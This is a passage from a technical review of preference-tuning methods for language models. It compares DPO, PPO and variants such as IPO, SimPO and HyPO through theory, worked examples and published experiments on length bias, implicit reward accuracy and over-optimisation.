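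Over-optimisation in DPO is hard to detect from the training statistics. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, a policy's win rate had little or no relation to its loss or the accuracy of its implicit reward. As with PPO, developers need outside judges to know when to stop training, so DPO still requires some text generation, though far less than PPO.

### Length

DPO can also turn a slight preference for longer answers into a strong one. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue and on summaries. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summary data. After ordinary DPO, the policy extrapolated far beyond these lengths, producing answers about twice as long as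 those in the data. Lower values of β produced longer answers.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the loss itself is sensitive to length. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so the same change per token alters the reward more for a long answer. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01, the total rises by 2 for a 200-token answer but by 0.5 for a 50-token one. The paper's modified loss, LD-DPO, shortened outputs by 10 to 40% while improving performance.

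Park and colleagues subtract a length penalty of α per token from the reward in the original objective. Repeating the DPO derivation then gives

L = −log σ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) + α|y_w| − α|y_l|)

where |y| is the number of tokens. If the preferred answer is longer, its extra length already explains part of the labeller's choice, and the policy has less to learn from the pair. With α = 0.01, the starting weight falls from 0.5 to 0.38 when the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer, and rises to 0.62 when it is 50 tokens shorter.

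The penalty brought answer lengths close to those of the SFT model. Runs with the penalty and a low β produced answers about as long as ordinary DPO runs at β = 0.5, and won nearly 20% more often on dialogue and nearly 15% more often on summaries. GPT-4 was the judge, but its known bias toward long answers can't explain gains at similar length. The penalty does not prevent over-optimisation, however. When Rafailov and colleagues tested it in their 2024 paper, the win rate still rose and then fell.

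### The implicit reward as a judge of new answers

Every DPO policy has an implicit reward, which developers can use to rank answers and compare with an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs. Huang and colleagues trained both on the same pairs from OpenAI's summary data, in the same order, with the same learning rate and for one pass through the data. The implicit reward was less accurate than the reward model on held-out pairs at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds.

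Huang and colleagues suggest several reasons but don't test them. The reward model's loss applies to one number at the end of the answer, while DPO's loss depends on every token. A reward model can also change its score easily through its final layer. With their β of 0.05, a DPO policy has to change the odds between two answers by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, to create a reward gap of 1.

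Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that an explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit one only on unfamiliar data. They trained models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on several datasets of chat, instructions and summaries. The explicit model did better in 52% of comparisons on held-out pairs from the same dataset, which is no real advantage, and in over 90% on other datasets. The difference in accuracy on those other datasets was modest, averaging 3 percentage points and reaching at most 7. They gave DPO two passes through the data and tuned its learning rate separately, which may explain why they, unlike Huang and colleagues, saw no gap on familiar data.

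*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that results depend on the kind of unfamiliar data. The table shows average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on general chat.

| Test answers | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
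| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Their explanation for the first two rows is that the implicit reward depends heavily on exact wording. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of an answer, which is similar for answers with similar meanings. The implicit reward comes from token probabilities, which must add up to 1 at each position. If training raises the probability of "Yes" as the first word of a good answer, it may lower that of "Certainly", although both express agreement.

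A small experiment showed this. The team wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained models to prefer agreement. Explicit reward models and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. That is far below chance, so training had raised the implicit rewards of paraphrases that disagreed above those of paraphrases that agreed.

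The same paper tests a popular alternative explanation, that the implicit reward is less accurate than an explicit reward model because a DPO policy must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. The task was to find a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is hard to do but easy to check. The implicit reward identified correct routes with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, even though the DPO policy could not produce any. A policy can therefore learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them.

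The advantage of the implicit reward on mathematics and code remains unexplained. Lin and colleagues' results do not directly contradict this advantage, because their unfamiliar datasets contained mostly chat and summaries. When Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on chat and code, both kinds of reward had accuracy close to chance.

The 2024 over-optimisation study found almost no relation between a policy's accuracy as a judge and the quality of its answers, so low accuracy doesn't by itself prove that the answers are worse. Low accuracy matters more when developers use the implicit reward to label new pairs. Lin and colleagues did this for two further rounds of DPO and reached a win rate of 11.1% against GPT-4, compared with 13.9% when an explicit reward model supplied the labels.

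### Modified losses

Researchers have proposed dozens of replacements for the DPO loss. The table shows three that target failures described above. As in the training loop, u_w and u_l are log(π/π_ref) for the preferred and rejected answers.

| Method | Change to the loss | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | (u_w − u_l − 1/(2β))² | The gap can grow without limit |
| SimPO | Compares average log-probability per token, without a reference policy, and requires a lead of at least γ | Long answers |
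| Cal-DPO | Adds penalties that hold u_w near 1/(2β) and u_l near −1/(2β) | The preferred answer's probability can fall |

At β = 0.1, IPO has a target gap of 5. If the gap reaches 7, IPO narrows it, whereas DPO would keep widening it for a pair with a single label. In the 2024 over-optimisation study, IPO stayed closer to the reference policy and over-optimised less than DPO. IPO did not remove likelihood displacement, which also appeared when Razin and colleagues repeated their single-prompt experiments with IPO. This is expected, because IPO's loss, like DPO's, depends only on the gap.

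SimPO has the strongest reputation among DPO variants. *ConfPO* (2025) reports that SimPO clearly beats DPO on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, while many other variants show no consistent advantage. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) recommends SimPO as the default for most developers, but controlled tests have been less favourable.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, gave each method the same SFT stage, searched over at least six values of β and four learning rates, and used the same two chat benchmarks. After tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse, which suggests that much of the reported improvement came from comparing well-tuned new methods with a less well-tuned DPO.

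Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested DPO and 19 variants of its loss on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. None of the variants was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was 11.5 percentage points worse. But with 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO with 83.9% and IPO with 81.4%. Part of SimPO's lead came from writing answers in the format the test required.

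Li's result does not prove that the variants are all equal. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO on average, but the difference was not statistically significant with five runs per method and a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Li also found a bug that had made runs with different random seeds identical. Reruns of five methods confirmed their order at the smaller model size, but most of the 7-billion-parameter results still come from effectively one run each. In a narrower test on writing product reviews, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) also found no consistent improvement over DPO from IPO, ORPO or two other variants.

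Gorbatovski and colleagues found that losses that compare the two answers with each other, as DPO, IPO and SimPO do, generally worked better than losses that set a separate target for each answer. Cal-DPO sets separate targets, so directly correcting the falling probability of preferred answers did not make it a better method overall.

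## When PPO and DPO have the same solution and when they do not

DPO's derivation starts from π*, the policy that PPO tries to approach, so the two methods should produce the same model under certain assumptions about the labels, the data and the networks. Most theoretical papers comparing them replace PPO with an ideal algorithm that finds the exact optimal policy for a given reward model. Their results therefore apply to the two-stage method as a whole, and do not cover clipping, value models or anything else that can go wrong in a PPO run.

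### The two problems side by side

| | Two-stage method with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| What training adjusts | The reward model's scores, then the policy | The policy only |
| Answers used to train the policy | New answers from the current policy | The fixed answers in the preference pairs |
| Labels on those answers | The reward model's scores | People's choices |
| Role of the KL divergence | A penalty averaged over the policy's own answers | No separate penalty; the reference policy enters only through the log-ratios of the paired answers |

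He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, reduce the contrast to the two middle rows. DPO has human labels, but only on fixed answers. The two-stage method trains on current answers, but with learned labels. For one preference pair, they write the objective behind DPO as

Σ π(y|x) [r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))], summed over y_w and y_l only

This is the objective J with every answer outside the pair left out, so if the pair is A and B, the sum does not depend on C. He et al. predict that DPO may keep improving on the fixed pairs while the answers the policy generates get worse, and that the two-stage method may follow the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers. Only the first failure appeared in their test.

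The two sources of labels are not fully independent, because the reward model learned from the same human comparisons. The two-stage method therefore has no extra human information about the new answers, only a different way of generalising from the existing comparisons to them.

### Conditions for the same solution

The two methods have the same solution if four conditions hold:

- People choose between answers at the rates that the Bradley–Terry model predicts from some set of true scores.
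- The comparisons connect all the answers that the policy could give, directly or through other answers.
- The networks can represent the true scores and the policy π*.
- There is enough data to reveal the true choice rates, and training reaches the exact optimum.

In the three-answer example, the reward model then learns scores of 2, 1 and 0, up to a constant, and the best policy for those scores is π*. DPO fits a policy whose implicit reward is 1 higher for A than for B and 1 higher for B than for C. At β = 1, this means the ratios π/π_ref for A, B and C are in the proportion e² to e to 1. Because probabilities add up to 1, the only policy that fits gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10, which is π* again. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove the general result for preferences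 that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### Missing comparisons

Now suppose labellers compare only A with B, still at β = 1. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the implicit rewards of A and B differ by 1, and many policies meet that condition.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average true score | Score for C that makes this policy optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π* | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 1.38 | 0 |
| Another with the same DPO loss | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 4.44 |

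The last column shows that a reward model has the same problem. No comparison involves C, so a model that scores C at 4.44 fits the data as well as one that scores it at 0. With the score of 4.44, an exact optimiser would produce the second policy. The data do not favour either method, but the methods treat C differently. A reward model scores C by generalising from A and B. In DPO, the probability of C changes as a side effect of training on A and B, which is how likelihood displacement can make a wrong answer more likely. PPO also samples C as it becomes common, and then applies both the reward model's score and the KL penalty to it.

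Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that the problem is worse for DPO. Their theorem states that every policy PPO can reach from a dataset also minimises DPO's loss, but that some policies that minimise DPO's loss are ones PPO cannot reach. The first half of the proof is sound under ideal conditions. The gaps between the implicit rewards of the best policy for any reward model match the gaps between that model's scores, so if the reward model minimises its loss, the policy minimises DPO's.

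DPO can also have solutions that PPO cannot produce, as one example shows. The reference policy gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison prefers the first answer to the second. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises DPO's loss. PPO cannot produce this policy because the formula for π* multiplies each answer's reference probability by a finite number, so the third answer's probability stays at zero.

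A language model computes probabilities by exponentiating logits, so it never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. If the third answer had a reference probability of one in a million, a reward model could make it nine times as probable as the first by scoring it 15.3 points higher at β = 1, or 0.77 points higher at β = 0.05. More generally, when no probability is zero, any policy that minimises DPO's loss is also the best policy for a reward model that fits the data equally well, namely the policy's own implicit reward. The two sets of solutions are then the same. Xu and colleagues' practical concern still applies, since DPO and PPO may still tend to find different solutions, as they did in a small synthetic test in the same paper.

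*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) criticises the example for other reasons, namely that it assumes labels that always agree, which would require an unlimited reward, and that it allows DPO's implicit reward to be arbitrarily wrong. In the paper's own example, the implicit reward is nearly correct on every answer the reference policy gives. If it is 0.1 too low on all of them at β = 1, about 10% of the policy's probability is left over and can go to an answer the reference policy never gives. The KL divergence is then infinite, so J is minus infinity.

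This example also requires a reference probability of zero. If the probability were one in a million, the misplaced 10% would add about 1.1 to the divergence. That loss is finite, though still serious when scores range from 0 to 2.

Song and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't depend on zeros. For both methods, the shortfall in J is at most proportional to

C × √(average squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's answers)

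The factor C measures coverage. It is the largest value that π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) can take, and it converts an error on the reference policy's answers into an error on the trained policy's. For DPO, the maximum is over all possible policies. In the three-answer example, C is 5 because a policy could always answer A, which has a reference probability of 0.2. In a real model, a long answer may have a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ or less, so C can be e¹⁰⁰ or more, which makes the guarantee useless. For the two-stage method, the maximum is only over policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R′/β, where R′ is the largest absolute score that the reward model can give. The two-stage guarantee is therefore never worse than DPO's and may be much better.

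The two-stage method has a better guarantee because its scores are limited. If developers clip scores to between 0 and 2, the worst reward model that fits the data on A and B gives A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and 2, and the best policy then gives C 68% of the time instead of 90%. Clipping or normalising scores is common in PPO, but there is no natural equivalent for DPO's implicit reward. However, the resulting limit on divergence can be very loose. With scores between −2 and 2 and β = 0.05, it allows a divergence of 80, which is within the range where Huang and colleagues' PPO policies collapsed. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a limited divergence can still allow an exponentially large ratio on a single answer.

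To test their explanation, they added to DPO only what it lacks according to the theory. The resulting method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the preference pairs and adds a KL penalty on new, unlabelled answers from the current policy. In summarisation experiments with Pythia models, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO, as judged by GPT-4, and a lower divergence from the reference policy.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
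|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO's win rates were still lower than those of PPO in earlier work with a similar set-up, so missing KL control probably accounts for only part of DPO's disadvantage there. The three-answer example shows why a KL penalty may not be enough. The policy closest to the reference policy, among those that fit the A and B comparisons exactly, gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.35, 0.32 and 0.33. The penalty keeps C from taking most of the probability, but it provides no information that C is wrong.

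### Labels that always agree

If everyone chose A over B, the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers would grow without limit, and so would the gap between DPO's implicit rewards. As Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out, the best policy would then never give B, whatever the value of β.

People rarely all prefer the same answer, but a small sample of labels often makes it look as if they do. If people prefer one answer 80% of the time, three independent labels will all agree 52% of the time. Most preference pairs have only one label, so they always look unanimous.

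In theory this affects both methods equally, because a reward model trained to the exact optimum would also have infinite gaps. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the two-stage method is more robust in practice because reward models never reach that optimum. Suppose developers stop training the reward model when A is 3 points ahead of B. The best policy then prefers A to B by odds of 8 to 1 at β = 1 but only 1.1 to 1 at β = 3, so β again limits how far the policy moves. In DPO, the same training step fits the labels and moves the policy, so fitting the labels too closely also moves the policy too far. Developers can stop DPO early too, but they then have to find one stopping point that suits both the fit to the labels and the distance the policy moves.

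Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to both methods maximising the log-odds that an answer wins a comparison. Raising a win rate from 98% to 99% increases the log-odds about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. They designed IPO to maximise the win rate itself. Because the win rate can't exceed 100%, IPO's loss has a finite target even when every label agrees.

### Does equivalence fail when the optimal policy prefers the worse answer?

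Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that DPO's derivation has a hidden assumption: for every preference pair, π* must give the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. According to their theorem, DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if every pair satisfies

log [π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] > −[r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)]/β

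The three-answer example does not meet this condition at β = 2. For A over B, the left side is log 0.4, or −0.92, and the right side is −0.5. The best policy gives B 49% of the time and A 33%, although people prefer A.

DPO nevertheless finds the same policy. Suppose that labellers choose at Bradley–Terry rates, so 73% of the A and B pairs favour A. DPO's loss is then lowest when A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 1. At β = 2, this means the log-ratio of A to B must rise by 0.5, from −0.92 to −0.42, which makes A 0.66 times as probable as B, the same ratio as in π*. If the data also include comparisons of B and C, DPO recovers the whole of π*. It only has to learn the correct gaps in reward, and the better answer does not have to become the more probable one.

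The stated condition also cannot hold for a dataset that contains both orders of the same pair, because π* would have to prefer A to B and also B to A. Bradley–Terry data will normally contain both orders if labellers judge the same two answers often enough, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two solutions are identical in that setting.

If every recorded label favours A, DPO keeps widening the gap and eventually moves past π*. A reward model trained to the optimum on the same labels would also widen the gap this way, so the cause is the one-sided data, not the ranking in π*.

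The rest of the argument is a fair criticism of the objective that the two methods share. Yang and colleagues define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that favour the preferred answer more than the reference policy does but still rank it second. At β = 2, π* itself is in this space, and they accept that RLHF can produce such policies as a correct trade-off between reward and divergence. A developer who wants the preferred answer to rank first needs a different objective, so their own method, CPO, adds a margin to DPO's loss. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, CPO scored 32.6% on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, compared with 28.9% for DPO. This result supports the new objective, but it is not evidence that DPO and RLHF had different objectives.

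### Networks that cannot represent the solution

Real networks cannot represent every policy or every set of scores, so PPO and DPO can have different solutions even with unlimited data. Suppose that A's true score is 5 instead of 2, and that training can only change the probabilities of A and C by the same factor. A then always has 40% of their combined probability, as it does in the reference policy. Labellers compare pairs drawn from the reference policy, and β is 1. The table shows the best available policy under each of three criteria.

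| Criterion | A | B | C | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage method with a perfect reward model | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 1.62 |
| DPO | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 1.55 |
| Smallest forward KL, KL(π*‖π) | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 1.44 |

The two-stage method compares average scores. A and C together average 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 2, which is more than B's score of 1, so raising the probability of both is worthwhile even though C is wrong. DPO fits win rates instead. A beats B 98% of the time, but C beats B only 27% of the time, so with the same weights the pair beats B in only 55% of comparisons. DPO gives A's large lead little weight because A's win rate would hardly change if its score rose from 5 to 10.

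In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out which method does better in each case. They also consider online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to newly labelled answers. These answers come from a sampling policy that can change as the policy being trained changes.

| What the networks can represent | Result with unlimited data and exact training |
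|---|---|
| Both the true scores and π* | Both methods reach π* |
| The true scores but not π* | The two-stage method is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| π* but not the true scores | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| Neither, but the reward model and the policy can express the same reward gaps | The two are equal, and online DPO can beat both |
| Neither, and one network is more expressive | Either can win |

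The third row is the reverse of the worked example. If the reward model cannot distinguish A from C but the policy can, the reward model loses information that DPO would have used. InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than its largest policy, but nobody can directly determine which row a real system belongs to.

Shi and colleagues tested several of these cases with the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. The two-stage method beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, but lost when only the reward model was weak. It also lost when both were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two. The results match the theory, but because they created the weaknesses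 deliberately, the experiment does not show which weakness is more common in practice.

A policy may need more capacity than a reward model because it has to choose each token before the answer is finished. In the original three-answer example, suppose that A and B start with the same word and C with a different one. The reward model only has to learn the scores 2, 1 and 0. At β = 1, the policy has to learn that the word shared by A and B is worth

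log [(0.2 × e² + 0.5 × e)/0.7] = 1.40

This number depends on the scores of both possible endings and on how often the reference policy would choose each. In a long answer, every token has such a value, which depends on the rewards of all possible continuations and their probabilities under the reference policy. A simple rule about whole answers can therefore become a complicated function of tokens.

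Shi and colleagues use this to argue that DPO also needs more data. They analyse two-token answers with a reward that depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink at a rate of (k log d)/n, while DPO's shrinks at a rate of d/n. If 50 out of 1,000 features matter, the two rates are 345/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants.

The proof of this advantage is limited because the faster rate requires an estimator that directly restricts how many features it uses. The computationally efficient alternative has a guaranteed rate of only √((k log d)/n). The lower limit on DPO's error is proved for n of at least around d², or a million comparisons in this example. With that many comparisons, the efficient estimator's error guarantee is 0.019, which is weaker than DPO's 0.001. Ordinary reward model training uses neither estimator. The GPT-2 experiment is better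 evidence for the practical claim. With between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, the reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, and its advantage grew as the number of comparisons fell.

The last row of the worked example is relevant to a different explanation, which concerns the direction of the KL divergence. Maximising J is the same as minimising the reverse KL, KL(π‖π*). Ji and colleagues argue that DPO minimises the forward KL, KL(π*‖π), which forces a limited policy to spread its probability over everything that π* might give. In the example, π* gives A 95% of the time, so the forward KL is smallest when A is very common, even though that makes C more common still.

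However, ordinary DPO gave a different policy from minimising the forward KL in that example. Ji and colleagues' theorem applies to a generalised DPO loss with a very large number of answers per prompt and graded labels from a reward model. It does not cover ordinary pairs in which one answer wins, so describing DPO on those pairs as minimising the forward KL is at most an analogy.

The experiments are more convincing for the generalised loss than for ordinary DPO. One compared generalised DPO with EXO, a method that matches the reverse KL, on summaries from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a reward model supplying the labels for both. GPT-4 preferred EXO's summaries to the SFT model's 88.5% of the time, compared with 70% for generalised DPO. In a separate test on film reviews, generalised DPO improved on ordinary DPO with four answers per prompt but got worse with eight, as the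 theory predicts. EXO also beat ordinary DPO on human preference pairs, by 83% to 57%, but in that test EXO softened the labels so that no answer won with certainty, which could have improved its results by itself.

### Why a reward model might help without adding information

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why two-stage methods often do better than DPO. This is puzzling because a reward model learns from the preference pairs and cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do. Sampling new answers and scoring them adds none either.

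They first prove that PPO and DPO have the same solution if the reward model can express exactly the same reward functions as the policy's implicit reward. The best fit to the data is then the same function in both cases, and turning it into a policy gives DPO's solution. With a reference policy, the proof also requires that the policy class contains the solution. The result holds for any amount of data and any coverage. It agrees with the A and B example, where the two methods had the same set of equally good solutions.

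Next, they compared the two approaches on summarisation with Pythia models. They used the DPO loss for both, instead of PPO, to rule out differences between algorithms. The offline version trained on the human preference pairs. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model, and sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy. The reward model's highest- and lowest-ranked summaries formed a new preference pair. Both versions trained for the same number of steps with the same settings. GPT-4o preferred the online version's summaries more often, by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when they used smaller fractions of the preference data. Online training also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, with no new human labels.

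Swamy and colleagues considered five existing or natural explanations and found evidence against each as the whole story.

| Proposed reason for the online advantage | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The policy's own answers are more informative | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the old data |
| Offline DPO does not stay close enough to the reference policy | Both versions used the same regularisation |
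| Online training is an easier optimisation problem | Both used the same loss, and nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly helped |
| Reward models can make use of more varied data | Online training still helped when all the data came from the SFT model |
| Reward models generalise better to new answers | They did, but they were already more accurate on familiar data, which also needs explaining |

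The evidence in the first two rows is weaker than the rest. The A and B example has many solutions with the same loss, and new answers can affect which one training finds even if they carry no new human information. If a policy gives C 90% of the time, sampling from it will soon produce C, which the reward model will then score. Using the same regularisation on both versions does not remove this difference, because the DPO loss constrains the policy only on the answers in its data. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge they can't conclusively rule out these factors.

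They favour a sixth explanation, that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. In their maze example, a model can judge a route by checking that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, but to produce one it must know the right direction at every point. If simple functions need less data to learn, a reward model can learn the simple rule for judging. Optimising that reward then finds a policy that is optimal for a simple reward, while DPO has to search through all policies, including those that correspond to very complicated rewards. They prove that the two-stage method is equivalent to fitting the data with only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, provided that the second stage loses nothing.

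Several of their results fit this account. When the team used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, a model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size, and a larger one did no better. This suggests that judging summaries doesn't require a large network. Reward models were also more accurate than implicit rewards on held-out pairs, even when the team removed the reference policy from the latter, so the reference policy can't be the only cause of the difference.

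Swamy and colleagues then predicted that online training would have no advantage when judging an output is no easier than producing one. They first tested this with two-word summaries, which leave the policy almost nothing to plan. Online training improved the offline policy's win rate by at most about one percentage point. They then replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. To judge by this measure, a model would have to know the human-written summary, which it could then write out itself. Online training brought no improvement in this test, while another pass of offline DPO improved the score slightly.

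Both predictions came true, but each result has another possible explanation. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. A reward model can't learn ROUGE-L well without seeing the human summaries, and a poor reward model would remove the online advantage whether or not judging a summary is easier than writing one.

Razin and colleagues' route-finding experiment also counts against part of the account, because the difficulty of producing correct routes did not make DPO's implicit reward worse at identifying them. But the DPO policy never produced a correct route, so an easily learned reward might still guide a policy to better answers than DPO produces from the same comparisons.

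## Experiments that compare PPO with DPO

Theory does not settle whether PPO or DPO trains the better model. The direct comparisons from 2023 and 2024 are dated because they used models that are now several generations old, but later papers still build on them.

### The original comparison (2023)

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task on which they could measure the objective exactly. A GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and labelled the preference pairs. They did 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and simpler methods, using four values of β for DPO and four target KL divergences for PPO. Every 100 steps they measured the policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference policy.

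DPO earned the highest reward at every divergence, beating even PPO runs that received the classifier's score directly instead of a learned reward. Reward model errors could not have held those runs back, and no policy can earn more than π* at the same divergence, so PPO must have fallen short of the optimum. But the labels were unusually clean because the classifier always chose the more positive review, so the result is weaker evidence about noisy human choices.

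The summarisation experiment trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on OpenAI's human comparisons of forum-post summaries. At a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base GPT-J model, while DPO's was much more stable. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

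People who compared the two methods' summaries directly preferred DPO's to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time when told to judge only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% of the time when told to judge conciseness as well. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and this was enough to put PPO ahead.

Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO model for their dialogue experiment. They tried a public PPO checkpoint trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, but found no prompt or temperature that made it beat a pretrained Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. A checkpoint this weak probably came from a failed run, so it is poor evidence about PPO itself. The team instead compared DPO with the best of 128 sampled answers, a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better.

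### Tuned PPO on dialogue, safety and code (2024)

Xu and colleagues examined whether better tuning would change these results. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on two preference datasets and 7- to 34-billion-parameter Code Llama models on programming problems. They also tested iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on newly generated answers. The table shows the main results, with the 34-billion-parameter model in the last column.

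| Training | Dialogue score | Helpfulness in the safety test | Safe answers | CodeContests problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | −2.12 | 52.1% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.611 | −2.86 | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | −2.96 | 99.9% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | +1.69 | 99.5% | 22.4% |

The dialogue data was HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of 170,000 comparisons, and the score came from a reward model that was not used in training. GPT-4 also compared PPO's and DPO's answers to 100 prompts, choosing PPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. If the methods were equally good, a gap this large would still appear about one time in five, so this result is weak evidence by itself. Human judges also favoured PPO, by 45% to 29%.

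The safety test used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The team combined the labels so that safety took priority. The model trained with PPO was much more helpful than those trained with ordinary or iterative DPO. It was also safer than the ordinary DPO model, though not quite as safe as the iterative one.

Starting from the same SFT model as PPO, DPO gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Extra fine-tuning on safe answers raised this to 71.8%, and removing preference pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe raised it to 95.8%. PPO reached 99.5% without either step.

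The same filtering hurt PPO, lowering its helpfulness to −8.04, below DPO's −2.86, and its share of safe answers to 94.9%. With no pairs of safe answers to compare, the reward model learned only about safety, and the policy often refused to answer. PPO's advantage on this dataset therefore depended on training its reward model with comparisons that covered helpfulness as well as safety.

The programming experiments used test cases instead of human judgements. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other program. For CodeContests, a set of competition problems, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. The improvement the paper highlights, from 16.4% to 22.4%, is over AlphaCode, an earlier system with 41 billion parameters. PPO improved on its own SFT model by 7.2 points, while DPO solved none of the problems.

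After one pass of training on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. Likelihood displacement may be the cause, because a correct program and an incorrect one can differ by only a few characters, but Xu and colleagues did not test this. The comparison was also unequal, since PPO received exact feedback on its own programs while DPO trained only on fixed examples. Iterative DPO, which used test results to label the model's own programs, still did worse than SFT.

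The results on APPS, another set of programming problems, varied with model size. The table shows the share of introductory problems that each model solved within five attempts.

| Code Llama size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO's gains on code did not extend to the smallest model, but PPO still beat iterative DPO at every size.

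DPO also depended more than PPO on the model it started from. In tests with a 13-billion-parameter model, DPO solved an average of 0.24% of APPS problems when the reference policy was the pretrained model and 12.8% when it was the SFT model. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1%, respectively. The SFT model's answers were closer to those in the preference data, which fits the view that DPO performs worse when its data comes from models unlike the policy.

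### What the PPO ablations explain

Xu and colleagues also tested which parts of their PPO setup mattered. They started from a basic version with 64 answers per batch and added three changes in turn. The CodeContests column shows the share of problems solved within 1,000 attempts, an easier test than submitting only ten programs.

| Version | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
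| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference policy as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

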